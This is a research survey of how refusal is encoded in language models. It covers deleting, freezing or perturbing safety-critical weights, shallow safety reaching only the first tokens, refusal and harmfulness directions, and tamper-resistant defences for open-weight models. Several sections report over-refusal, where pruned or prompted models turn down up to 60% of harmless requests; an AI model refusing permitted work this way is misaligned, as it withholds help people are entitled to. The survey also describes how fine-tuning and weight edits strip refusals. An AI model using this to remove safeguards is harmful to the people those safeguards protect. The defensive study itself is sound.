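If refusal depended only on these weights, freezing them should preserve it. That would help developers, because fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its refusals even when the training examples are harmless. Wei and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on ordinary instructions while freezing the weights that mattered most for safety.

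Freezing weights worked only against fine-tuning on very few examples. With 10 examples, freezing about two-thirds of the model lowered compliance with harmful requests from 53% to 23%. With 100, it lowered compliance only from 94% to 89%. Freezing a tenth of the model made almost no difference in either case.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original mechanism, but this remains a guess because they didn't trace any. Their results do clearly show that keeping the region intact doesn't guarantee refusal, even though refusal depends on it.

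Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, report more success with freezing. They sorted the units of Llama 2 Chat into those that serve only safety, only general ability, both or neither. They found that freezing 7.5% of the model's components let it keep its safety while it learned new tasks. Far fewer than 7.5% of the units serve only safety, so most of the frozen ones must be of another kind, presumably those that serve both purposes. If so, developers need to protect the units that serve both purposes as well as those that serve only safety.

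### Does sparse mean brittle?

Wei and colleagues propose that refusals break easily because so few weights are critical to them. There are several reasons to doubt this.

The 3% is only part of the refusal mechanism. To turn down a request for help with fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognise that it is criminal and write a suitable reply. Most of that work uses weights that ordinary tasks also need, which the search deliberately excluded. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores, shared or not, cut accuracy to about 35%, no better than guessing. Removing just the most important rank cut it to 38%. So some of the weights that refusal depends on most also support the model's general abilities, and these may include the weights that produce massive activations. The 3% measures how much of the safety mechanism someone can remove with little damage to other abilities,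 which is less than the share of the network that takes part in refusing.

Three per cent is also a lot of weights, about 200 million in the 7B model. Wei and colleagues applied their method only to safety, so they report no figure for other skills, such as writing French or solving equations. If those skills depend on equally small sets of weights, sparsity can't explain why safety in particular is fragile.

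The freezing experiment is further evidence against sparsity as the reason fine-tuning breaks refusals. If it were the reason, protecting the region should have helped much more. Sparsity does explain why a targeted deletion works. Fine-tuning may break refusals partly because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

Wei and colleagues suggest using the sparsity of safety-critical regions to measure how brittle a model's safety is. Validating this measure would require showing, across many models, that those with smaller regions stop refusing sooner. They studied only two models, both from the Llama 2 Chat family.

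### Other searches, other places

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, asked whether a few neurons could instead make an unsafe model safe. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions, then made a copy of each and trained it further to be harmless. While the instruction-following version wrote an answer, they kept replacing the values of selected neurons with those from the harmless copy.

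Replacing about 20,000 neurons, 3–6% of each model's total, recovered over 90% of the harmless copy's safety score. Replacing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had no effect. The 90% figure compares final scores. As a share of the improvement from safety training, recovery was 81–102% on the main test set but only 71–82% on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

These "safety neurons" pass a kind of sufficiency test, but the replacement values come from a complete harmless model and may depend on changes elsewhere in it. The training method also could only rescale values in the feed-forward blocks, so the search could not have found a change to the attention weights.

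In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched all the weights using a score called Expected Safety Impact. It combines two quantities: how strongly a judge model's safety rating responds to a small change in a weight, and how much weights of that kind typically vary. To check the score, they added random noise to the 1% of weights that scored highest. Llama 3 8B's compliance on HarmBench rose from 15% to 59%, while adding noise to a random 1% had almost no effect.

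In dense models, where every token passes through all the weights, the critical weights were mostly in the middle layers, especially in the matrices that produce attention values. In mixture-of-experts models, they were mostly in the experts of the late layers. The same test raised compliance in one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 3% to 24%. *SAFEx* and *MESA* also report that safety in mixture-of-experts models depends on a few experts, and *MESA* proposes a training method to spread safety across more of them.

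The search even found critical weights in Qwen2.5 14B before the model had any explicit safety training. Adding noise to those weights raised its compliance from 55% to 79%. So some of what these searches find must come from earlier training.

Later studies report smaller sets than the one in Llama 2 Chat, and findings differ on where in the network such sets are. Wei and colleagues found that safety and general ability overlap least in the feed-forward blocks, whereas *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* places most safety neurons in attention layers and reports different ones for different languages. The studies use different models and definitions of importance, which may explain part of the disagreement. The disagreement is still a reason not to treat any one list as the definitive safety region.

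Some of safety training's effect may be spread widely through a network. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, by Yang, Sondej and colleagues, examined how DPO, a common training method, makes four models less toxic. Dampening a few neurons that promote toxic language, the earlier explanation, accounted for only 2.5–24% of the effect. The rest came from shifts spread over all the feed-forward neurons. Toxic language is a different problem from answering harmful requests, but the result shows that a short list of important neurons can leave out most of what training changed.

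### Training with a map

Qi and colleagues used their scores to make unsafe models safer. They trained only the highest-scoring 1% of Llama 3 8B's weights for 100 steps on safety examples. Compliance on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around refusals, fell from 62.5% to 19.1%. Training a random 1% of the weights lowered it only to 55.6%.

Knowing where the weights were helped here, unlike in the fact-editing experiments of Hase and colleagues. Part of the advantage is nearly guaranteed by the method, because the score is higher for weights whose changes affect the safety rating more. The training was also short, so a longer run might narrow the gap.

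For developers who want to fine-tune an already safe model, Qi and colleagues let training change only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores. Training Llama 3 8B on school mathematics this way raised its compliance on HarmBench by 0.6 points, compared with 11.1 points when a random 10% could change. Both versions improved equally at mathematics. According to the abstract, the loss of safety is within 1%, which is about right for HarmBench, but the loss on WildJailbreak was between 1.7 and 2.0 points.

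This is compatible with the freezing result in Llama 2 Chat because it restricts training much more heavily, keeping nine-tenths of the model fixed. The restriction protects only developers who choose to use it, since someone who wants to remove the refusals can train any weights they like.

### Whether safety separates from ability

A cleaner defence would let fine-tuning change any weight and then remove the harmful part of the change. This would work only if safety had its own directions in weight space. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights.

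They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the main directions of the difference. Harmful training did not interact with these directions more than useful training did, as it should have if the directions were specific to safety. When the team kept only the part of an update that lay along these directions, both useful and harmful training were more effective than with random directions. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect on behaviour.

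Next they fine-tuned on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples and tried to filter the result. Mathematics scores and harmfulness fell together. With one setting of the filter, the effects on three Qwen2.5 models were roughly these:

| Model | Share of the added harmfulness removed | Share of the gain in mathematics lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79% | 75% |
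| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 86% |

The trade-off was fairly good for the smallest model and bad for the largest. These shares are sensitive to rounding, especially for the 7B model, whose mathematics score had risen by only seven points. Filtering along random directions gave broadly similar trade-offs, so the supposed safety directions offered no consistent advantage.

Comparing the updates directly also gave a discouraging result. In the models that the team had tuned specifically for safety, the safety update overlapped most with the update from mathematics. One would expect it to overlap most with the update from harmful training, with the two acting on the same directions in opposite ways.

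Chen and colleagues similarly found that the neurons most important for safety overlapped heavily with those most important for helpfulness, though not with those for reasoning. Safety and helpfulness required different values in the shared neurons, and setting these neurons to suit helpfulness made the models less safe. This may be why safety training often makes a model less helpful.

These results are compatible with the deletion in Llama 2 Chat. Wei and colleagues showed that someone can remove a part of the refusal mechanism that ordinary tasks hardly use. Ponkshe and colleagues showed that a developer can't use the main directions of safety training to separate good changes from bad ones. Refusal can depend on both a few separable weights and many shared ones, which makes it harder to protect because damaging either set can break it.

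The paper's title is stronger than its experiments support. The experiments tested particular candidate directions, and the comparison of activations measured the overlap of many directions together, which could miss a single important one. Other researchers have found one direction in the activations that largely controls refusal.

### Spreading refusal over more neurons

If deleting a small set of neurons stops refusals, a developer can try to train the model so that refusal doesn't depend on any small set. SafeNeuron (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the safety neurons, freezes them, and continues safety training so that the rest of the network has to learn to refuse as well.

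*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the safety neurons' output to zero whenever the model trains on a harmful request, so the model has to refuse without them. On harmless requests, all neurons stay on and the model learns to match the original model's answers. Oh and colleagues had used much the same idea against collapse, randomly disabling critical weights during fine-tuning.

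To test the defence, the team searched the trained model for safety neurons again and deleted whatever they found. This matters because training could simply have moved the weak point. These are the numbers of successful attacks, out of 313 harmful requests, for five of the ten models:

| Model | No defence | SafeNeuron | Mask2Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 253 | 137 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 270 | 56 | 44 |
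| Llama 3 8B | 261 | 54 | 1 |
| Gemma 7B | 210 | 23 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 80 | 270 | 36 |

Successful attacks fell on all ten models, from a range of 80–279 to a range of 1–44. The comparison with SafeNeuron is less reliable, because Ying and colleagues copied its results from the original paper but measured the other two columns themselves. In the DeepSeek row, SafeNeuron appears to more than triple the number of successful attacks, which is unlikely and suggests that the two sets of measurements aren't comparable.

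The best evidence that location matters is a control experiment in which the team switched off random neurons during training instead of the safety neurons. Against Qwen2.5 1.5B, 209 attacks succeeded with random neurons switched off, compared with 2 when the same number of safety neurons were switched off. Two other models showed the same pattern. Lee and colleagues had found no benefit from targeting the right weights in unlearning, where the aim was to change what the model said. Knowing which neurons to target clearly helps when the aim is to make the model stop depending on them.

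The defence also worked against a second published attack, which chooses neurons differently. That attack had succeeded on about 96% of HarmBench requests in undefended models, but it succeeded on 12% in a defended Llama 2 7B and 1% in a defended Gemma 2 9B. When the team deleted far more neurons from a defended Llama 3.2 1B, the model stopped writing coherent text before it became widely compliant.

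The side effects varied by model. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 73.6% to 79.4% in Qwen2.5 7B but fell from 33.2% to 26.5% in Gemma 7B. The check for over-refusal, the habit of turning down harmless requests, was weak. The team looked for refusal phrases in answers to 100 mathematics problems and found none. But over-refusal usually appears with harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a weed or a computer process, and a model could pass this test and still refuse those.

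Ying and colleagues tested only the deletion of neurons. They say their results don't cover an attacker who retrains the model or edits its weights freely. Freezing weights had already failed to protect Llama 2 Chat against fine-tuning.

Several other teams have tried to spread safety across more of the network. *NeuronGuard* (2026) updates its list of critical neurons during training, since these change as the weights do. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) switches off random neurons as well as targeted ones, and also covers models that read images. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains for redundancy in broader features of the activations. It found that this training also made four models much harder to break by removing safety neurons.

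### Pruning that makes a model refuse more

Deleting weights can also make a model more likely to refuse. Wei and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 Chat became slightly more resistant to attacks when they removed the weights least relevant to safety. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, turned this into a method. They compare a model's harmful answers with its safe ones, find the weights that contribute disproportionately to the harmful ones, and remove about 3% of the model in small steps.

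In Mistral 7B, the refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. The price was more over-refusal and lower-quality answers:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Answer quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% to 1.2% | 22.7% to 46.0% | 8.07 to 7.13 |
| Mistral Nemo | 24.2% to 4.3% | 17.7% to 25.3% | 8.78 to 7.67 |
| Mistral Small | 15.8% to 3.8% | 16.3% to 24.3% | 8.90 to 8.06 |

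The assistant refuses almost half of the harmless requests in the test, so it is hard to accept the paper's description of the loss of usefulness as minimal. The two larger models refuse fewer harmless requests, but their answers get worse by about as much. Still, the alternatives weren't obviously better. A long safety prompt eliminated unsafe answers from Mistral 7B, but the model then refused 60% of harmless requests.

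Si and colleagues describe the deleted weights as an "unsafe ticket", a small subnetwork responsible for harmful behaviour. However, refusals in Mistral 7B rose by 37.5 points on harmful requests and by 23.3 points on harmless ones, which suggests a simpler explanation, that much of the effect is a general shift towards refusing.

In the paper's own analysis, pruning lowered the probabilities the model assigned to the opening tokens of harmful answers and raised those of refusal phrases, but it barely changed how the model processed the harmful requests. The model can apparently still interpret what the user is asking for, and it probably still contains the information needed to answer.

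## Whether safety training is only a few tokens deep

The pruning that made Mistral 7B refuse more often mainly changed how the model's answers began. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that ordinary safety training does much the same. They call safety training shallow if it mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to start a refusal. A model trained this way is likely to complete a harmful request if those tokens don't begin a refusal.

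### Comparing two models token by token

To measure depth, the team compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, the raw text predictors from which they were trained. They used 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer written by a version of GPT-3.5 whose safeguards no longer worked. Both models read the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and each assigned probabilities to the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart these probabilities are:

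D_k = Σ P_chat(v) × ln(P_chat(v) / P_base(v)), summed over all tokens v

As an invented example, suppose the first token can only be "I", which starts a refusal, or "Sure". The base model gives them probabilities of 10% and 90%, and the chat model gives them 99% and 1%. The divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.90), or about 2.22. Now suppose two tokens are possible at position 20, with probabilities of 70% and 30% in the base model and 72% and 28% in the chat model. The divergence there is only about 0.001.

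In both pairs of models, the divergence between the chat model and its base model was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. Safety training may not explain the whole decline, because earlier researchers had seen a similar decline on other kinds of text. But a chat model that reliably broke off harmful answers at token 20 would differ sharply from its base model there, and neither chat model did.

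The opening words of an answer also have a strong effect on base models. With no opening supplied, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. Starting each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered these rates to 2.1% and 1.0%. A base model's training text contains many refusals, so the model continues such an opening as a refusal. Safety training can therefore greatly reduce harmful answers by making these openings more likely. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

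Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. First, people who write example answers don't naturally start a harmful answer and then refuse. Second, when training instead rewards or penalises the model's own answers, nearly all of those answers soon begin with a refusal, so the model is rarely penalised for what it would write after a harmful start. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that language models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written.

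The probability of a complete harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. If the second factor stays near one, the model has almost no protection once it produces the first token of a harmful response.

### Two remedies

The first remedy trains the model to refuse even after starting a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse immediately. The rest of the time, they gave it the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to refuse from there. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its original answers.

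| Test on the 330 requests | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already contains 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already contains 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Prompt includes text optimised to prevent refusal | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst answer across many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, so the training did affect later parts of the answer. On a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The tests in the first two rows closely resemble the training examples, so the smaller improvement against optimised prompts probably better indicates how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks.

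The second remedy protects the opening tokens while someone fine-tunes the model. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and it changed the first few tokens most. The team therefore multiplied each token's gradient by a weight:

w_t = 2 / (1 + e^(−β_t Δ_t)), where Δ_t = ln P_original(token) − ln P_new(token)

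At the start, Δ_t is zero and the weight is 1, as in ordinary training. As the new model makes a token more likely than the original did, Δ_t becomes negative and the weight shrinks. A larger β_t makes it shrink faster. Once a token is about 7.4 times as likely as before, Δ_t is −2. With β_t = 2, the value used for tokens 2 to 5, the weight is then 0.04, so training on that token almost stops. With β_t = 0.1, the value used after token 5, the weight is still 0.90.

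With this constraint, the model gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests after fine-tuning on the harmful examples, compared with 88.9% after full ordinary fine-tuning. Weak constraints on every token lowered the rate only to 86.2%. Strong constraints on every token lowered it to 0.5%, but the model then solved only 2.1% of problems after fine-tuning on school mathematics, compared with 37.4% when only the early tokens had strong constraints. Protecting the first few tokens therefore prevented most of the harmful answers while still letting the model learn mathematics.

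For harmless fine-tuning, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps preserved safety nearly as well without the constraint as with it. After ordinary fine-tuning on summarising conversations, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to 23.4% of the requests. The gradual start alone cut this to 3.8%, and adding the constraint brought it to 3.2%. When the model was fine-tuned on harmful examples, the gradual start alone did nothing. The constraint could suit a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but anyone who has the weights can leave it out.

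### Four meanings of "shallow"

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls safety training fundamentally shallow and cites several kinds of evidence together. They concern different properties:

| Meaning of "shallow" | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Few weights | How much of the network someone has to change to stop refusals |
| Few output tokens | How far into an answer the effect of safety training reaches |
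| Few internal directions | How many patterns in the activations control refusal |
| Little training needed to undo | How quickly further training removes refusals |

Safety training can reach beyond the first few output tokens and still hold up poorly under fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the Llama 2 model that had learned to recover from a bad start gave harmful answers to 55.2% of requests, compared with 88.9% for the standard chat model. The extra depth helped much more against accidental damage. After fine-tuning on conversation summaries, the model gave harmful answers to 2.1% of requests, compared with 23.4% for the standard model.

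A change that mainly affects a few tokens doesn't have to be limited to a few weights either. Ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful examples could adjust all of Llama 2 Chat's weights, but its effect was largest at the start of the answer. Changing a few weights could also affect the whole answer, because the same weights process every token. The finding that roughly 3% of Llama 2 Chat's weights are behind refusal therefore doesn't show how many tokens deep its refusals go. The freezing experiment also showed that the small number of these weights doesn't explain why refusals are so easy to undo.

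A direction is a combination of entries in the residual stream. Every layer can add to it, so one direction may depend on millions of weights, whereas a few neurons can write in a few different directions. A direction can also stay active throughout an answer. The internal signal for harmfulness described below remains after training that removes refusals.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

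*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made a broader claim, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment, the later training that makes it a useful and safe assistant, mostly teaches it which style or format to use.

They tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-weight Llama model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. On 300 new prompts, human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had much more extensive training.

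This is good evidence that a pre-trained model needs few examples to become a capable assistant, but weaker evidence about safety, because only 13 of the examples dealt with harmful or toxic requests. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. The experiment also can't show that longer training changes only style, since a model trained on a million examples may learn more than it needs to write a good answer.

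Li and Kim suggest that safety training teaches a model that can already carry out harmful requests to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, along with a few standard ways to refuse. In their experiments, 1.3–1.4% of the model's units served only safety, and they take this as support for such a simple mechanism.

To look inside the model for the choice between refusing and answering, researchers compared its activations for a harmful request alone, the request followed by the start of a refusal, and the request followed by the start of a harmful answer. In safety-trained models, the activations for the request alone were closer to those for the refusal version in every layer. In models without safety training, they were closer to those for the harmful-answer version. So a change that looks simple from outside can show up throughout the network. However, the distances between activations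 don't show which layers cause the refusal.

Li and Kim also argue that a model should reconsider the choice at every token instead of making it once. They accept that "superficial" might no longer fit if training achieved this. In a later paper, *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (2025), they attribute the problem to expecting models to learn implicitly how to reason about safety, and propose giving them explicit signals instead.

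*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to measure how much of alignment is superficial. It isolates the part that a simple adjustment to the model's final choice of tokens can reproduce, then compares a model that has only this part with a fully aligned one. The superficial part made up much of alignment, especially for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but tasks that required reasoning or an understanding of context depended more on the rest.

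### Recognising harm and refusing

Later studies complicated the finding that a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that affect refusal independently, meaning that removing one hardly changes how strongly the others are expressed. They also found families of refusal directions spanning up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

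In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't do. Each had its own direction, and the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean they were identical. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. Refusal can therefore have a varied internal structure and still be controlled almost as if it had only one direction.

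Recognising harm also appears to be separate from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that activations at the last token of the user's request reflected whether the request was harmful, while activations at the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens, reflected whether the model was going to refuse.

Strengthening either signal can make a model refuse a harmless request, so the team couldn't distinguish the two signals by refusals alone. They added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". Strengthening the harmfulness signal changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful, while strengthening the refusal signal mostly left it at "No".

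A reader of the team's forum post objected that "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. The researchers agreed that their refusal direction may mainly make the model produce words typical of refusals, without representing a decision to decline. This weakens the case for calling it a "refusal direction", but the change from "No" to "Certainly" is still good evidence for a separate harmfulness signal.

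Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. The models stopped refusing these requests, but the fine-tuning had little effect on the internal harmfulness signal, which still distinguished them from harmless ones. A developer could use this signal to detect harmful requests. In a Qwen2 model, it identified 75% of harmful prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe requests.

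The signal can also return after an answer has begun. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined three kinds of prompt that get around refusals. The first weakened the refusal signal, the second the harmfulness signal, and the third both. The harmfulness signal came back as the models wrote their harmful answers, though less strongly for the third kind, and the models kept writing. For two of the three kinds, even the refusal signal returned strongly, apparently too late to change the answer.

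*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that a model's internal assessment of safety persists throughout its answer. The assessment is clearest at the special marker that opens the assistant's turn, and reinserting this marker partway through an answer made refusal more likely. So the limited depth that Qi and colleagues measured seems to arise largely because the model fails to act on information it still has.

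Chua and colleagues trained models to link the two signals, so that recognising harm at any point would trigger refusal. This cut the average success rate of four attacks by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They considered only attackers who write prompts, so the result doesn't show whether the link would survive fine-tuning.

### Models that reason before they answer

Another way to move safety beyond the opening words is to train a model to reason about the relevant rules before it answers, a method called deliberative alignment. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models, with up to 14 billion weights, to imitate the safety reasoning of seven reasoning models. The small models learned to reason this way but still sometimes gave unsafe answers, even after further training with reinforcement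 learning.

When a model answered a request unsafely, it often answered the same request safely in most of eight attempts. The unsafe answers also stayed closer to the model's behaviour before the reasoning training, in both token probabilities and activations. This suggests that the training added a safer way of responding without fully replacing the old one.

The researchers used this to choose, from eight attempts, the answer least similar to the earlier model's. Doing so reduced the success rate of attacks by 28–35% on average across three tests. Scores fell by 7.6% on mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge, though the researchers describe the loss of general ability as minimal. The results come from small models that imitate another model's reasoning, so they may not apply to a large model trained on its own.

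*ShallowDefend* (2026) repeats the token-by-token measurement on a model trained to assess a request, state a decision and then reply. The divergence, previously concentrated at the first tokens, was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on which decision the researchers inserted. A short stretch of text therefore still largely determined what followed, but it now came after the model had assessed the request. The training also made the reply somewhat safer, beyond the effect of the decision.

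Safety training can also affect later tokens without a separate reasoning stage. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer becomes. Between positions 20 and 100, log probability fell by an average of 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard training. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 8,000 times less likely than in the model without safety training, compared with 27 times under standard training. Even standard training therefore had a clear effect well beyond the first few tokens.

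None of these depth measurements shows that the training would last. The recovery-trained Llama 2 model's safety training was deeper but still not durable. *Beyond Safe Data* calls genuinely deep alignment an open challenge.

### A thin control over unchanged abilities

Strong evidence suggests that refusal in these models is a thin layer of control. A base model refuses once someone supplies the opening words of a refusal, and six steps of fine-tuning on 100 examples make a chat model comply with most harmful requests. So little training can hardly have taught the model everything in its harmful answers, so it must already have had most of that ability.

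But supplying the opening words leaves out the hardest part of refusing, which is telling harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the harm is implied or the wording is unfamiliar. Qi and colleagues added the opening words of a refusal to every request in their test, and all of those requests were harmful. A base model given "I apologize, but I cannot" after a request for a soup recipe would probably refuse that too.

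That judgement may draw on a large part of the network. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal varies more across types of harm than the refusal signal does. A small component could control refusal even if knowledge of what is harmful is spread across the network. Much of that knowledge probably comes from pre-training, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, and safety training may mainly connect it to refusal.

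Refusal is also unusually easy to produce with a few tokens, because many refusals start the same way, whereas honest answers have no standard opening. A false claim can come in the middle of an otherwise accurate answer, and a model pursuing an unwanted goal over a long task may never receive a request it ought to refuse. Training for honesty or for particular goals could still be shallow in any of the four senses, but researchers would have to test those behaviours directly, for example by comparing models at the point where an honest answer and a deceptive one diverge.

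## Safeguards built to survive or punish tampering

A company that runs a chat model on its own servers can decline to do the brief fine-tuning that removes refusals. If it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can do that fine-tuning themselves.

### Why the safeguard has to be in the weights

The developer of a closed model can filter prompts and answers, watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that these measures don't work reliably for a model people can download. Users can switch off the filters, and the developer can't recall the copies. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model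 with over three million downloads a month.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can strip the safeguards from an open model and publish the result. Most people who misuse an open model therefore don't need to know how to modify it. Thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already circulating, according to Casper and colleagues.

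That leaves whatever protection the developer can build into the weights. One option, filtering dangerous material out of the training data, has held up comparatively well. The methods described below are instead meant to make a finished model hard to misuse through further training. None can stop someone who has enough data and computing power to train a new model, so the realistic goal is to make tampering require more of both.

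### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, made an early attempt with a method called TAR. They first give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training. They then repeatedly simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and adjust the original weights so that the attack works less well. The training minimises

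λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the released weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low if the attacked model is still safe. L_retain keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text and keeps its residual stream close to what it was before. The two λs set how much each loss counts.

TAR treats the attacker's changes as a fixed amount added to the original weights θ, because calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the outcome of a whole attack is impractical. TAR computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to θ.

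The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When the team tried to maximise the attacker's error, the model learned to make that error very large for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. For hazardous knowledge, they got better results by rewarding high entropy, which means spreading the model's probabilities over many tokens. The simulated attacker then failed throughout its run.

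Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, many of them absent from training. They report that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and that the model kept its general abilities.

Later tests were less favourable. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) warn against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. Durability is hard to measure because, as Casper and colleagues explain, results can depend strongly on the attacker's training settings, and a safeguard that resists one kind of tampering may fail against another. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands of steps of tampering, but for methods applied after pre-training, outside testers have found resistance to several hundred steps at most.

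*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the version of Llama 3 8B that TAR's developers released. Before any tampering, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 45% for the standard model. Eight points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score after tampering by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that reduction may reflect a weaker model, because the score also depends on how specific and convincing the answers are.

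### Making harmful training destroy the model

TAR tries to make harmful training fail. Another approach is to make such training ruin the model. Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models" in 2023, and *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) developed the idea into SEAM, a method for language models.

It works on gradients. Each training step moves the weights against the gradient of the error. Let g_a be the gradient for harmful answers and g_b the gradient for ordinary ones. SEAM trains the model to minimise their cosine similarity:

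L_sd = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

The lowest possible value is −1, which means the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In that case, any step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_a = (0.8, 0.6) and g_b = (1, 0), so their similarity is 0.8. At a learning rate of 0.1, a step of harmful training moves the weights by (−0.08, −0.06). The error on ordinary text changes by about the dot product of that move with g_b, which is −0.08, so the model gets slightly better at ordinary tasks. If SEAM has reversed g_b to (−1, 0), the similarity is −0.8, and the same harmful step raises the error on ordinary text by about 0.08.

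An honest user gets the reverse effect. A step of ordinary training now moves the weights by (0.1, 0), which lowers the error on ordinary text and raises the error on harmful answers by 0.08. These effects hold only near the released weights, since gradients change as the weights move.

A short run of harmful training might end before the damage had built up. SEAM therefore also raises the model's error on harmful answers in advance, so that an attacker has further to go. The full objective is

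L = L_ul + α L_up + β L_sd

L_ul falls as the error on harmful answers rises, and L_up is the error on refusals of the same requests. The team set α to 1 and β to 0.01.

Minimising L_sd requires knowing how each gradient changes as the weights change. For seven billion weights, a full table of those changes would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Wang and colleagues avoid it by measuring a gradient g, shifting the weights slightly in a chosen direction δ and measuring again:

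change in g along δ ≈ (g(θ + εδ) − g(θ)) / ε

They used an ε of 0.001. Much smaller or larger values either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the trap.

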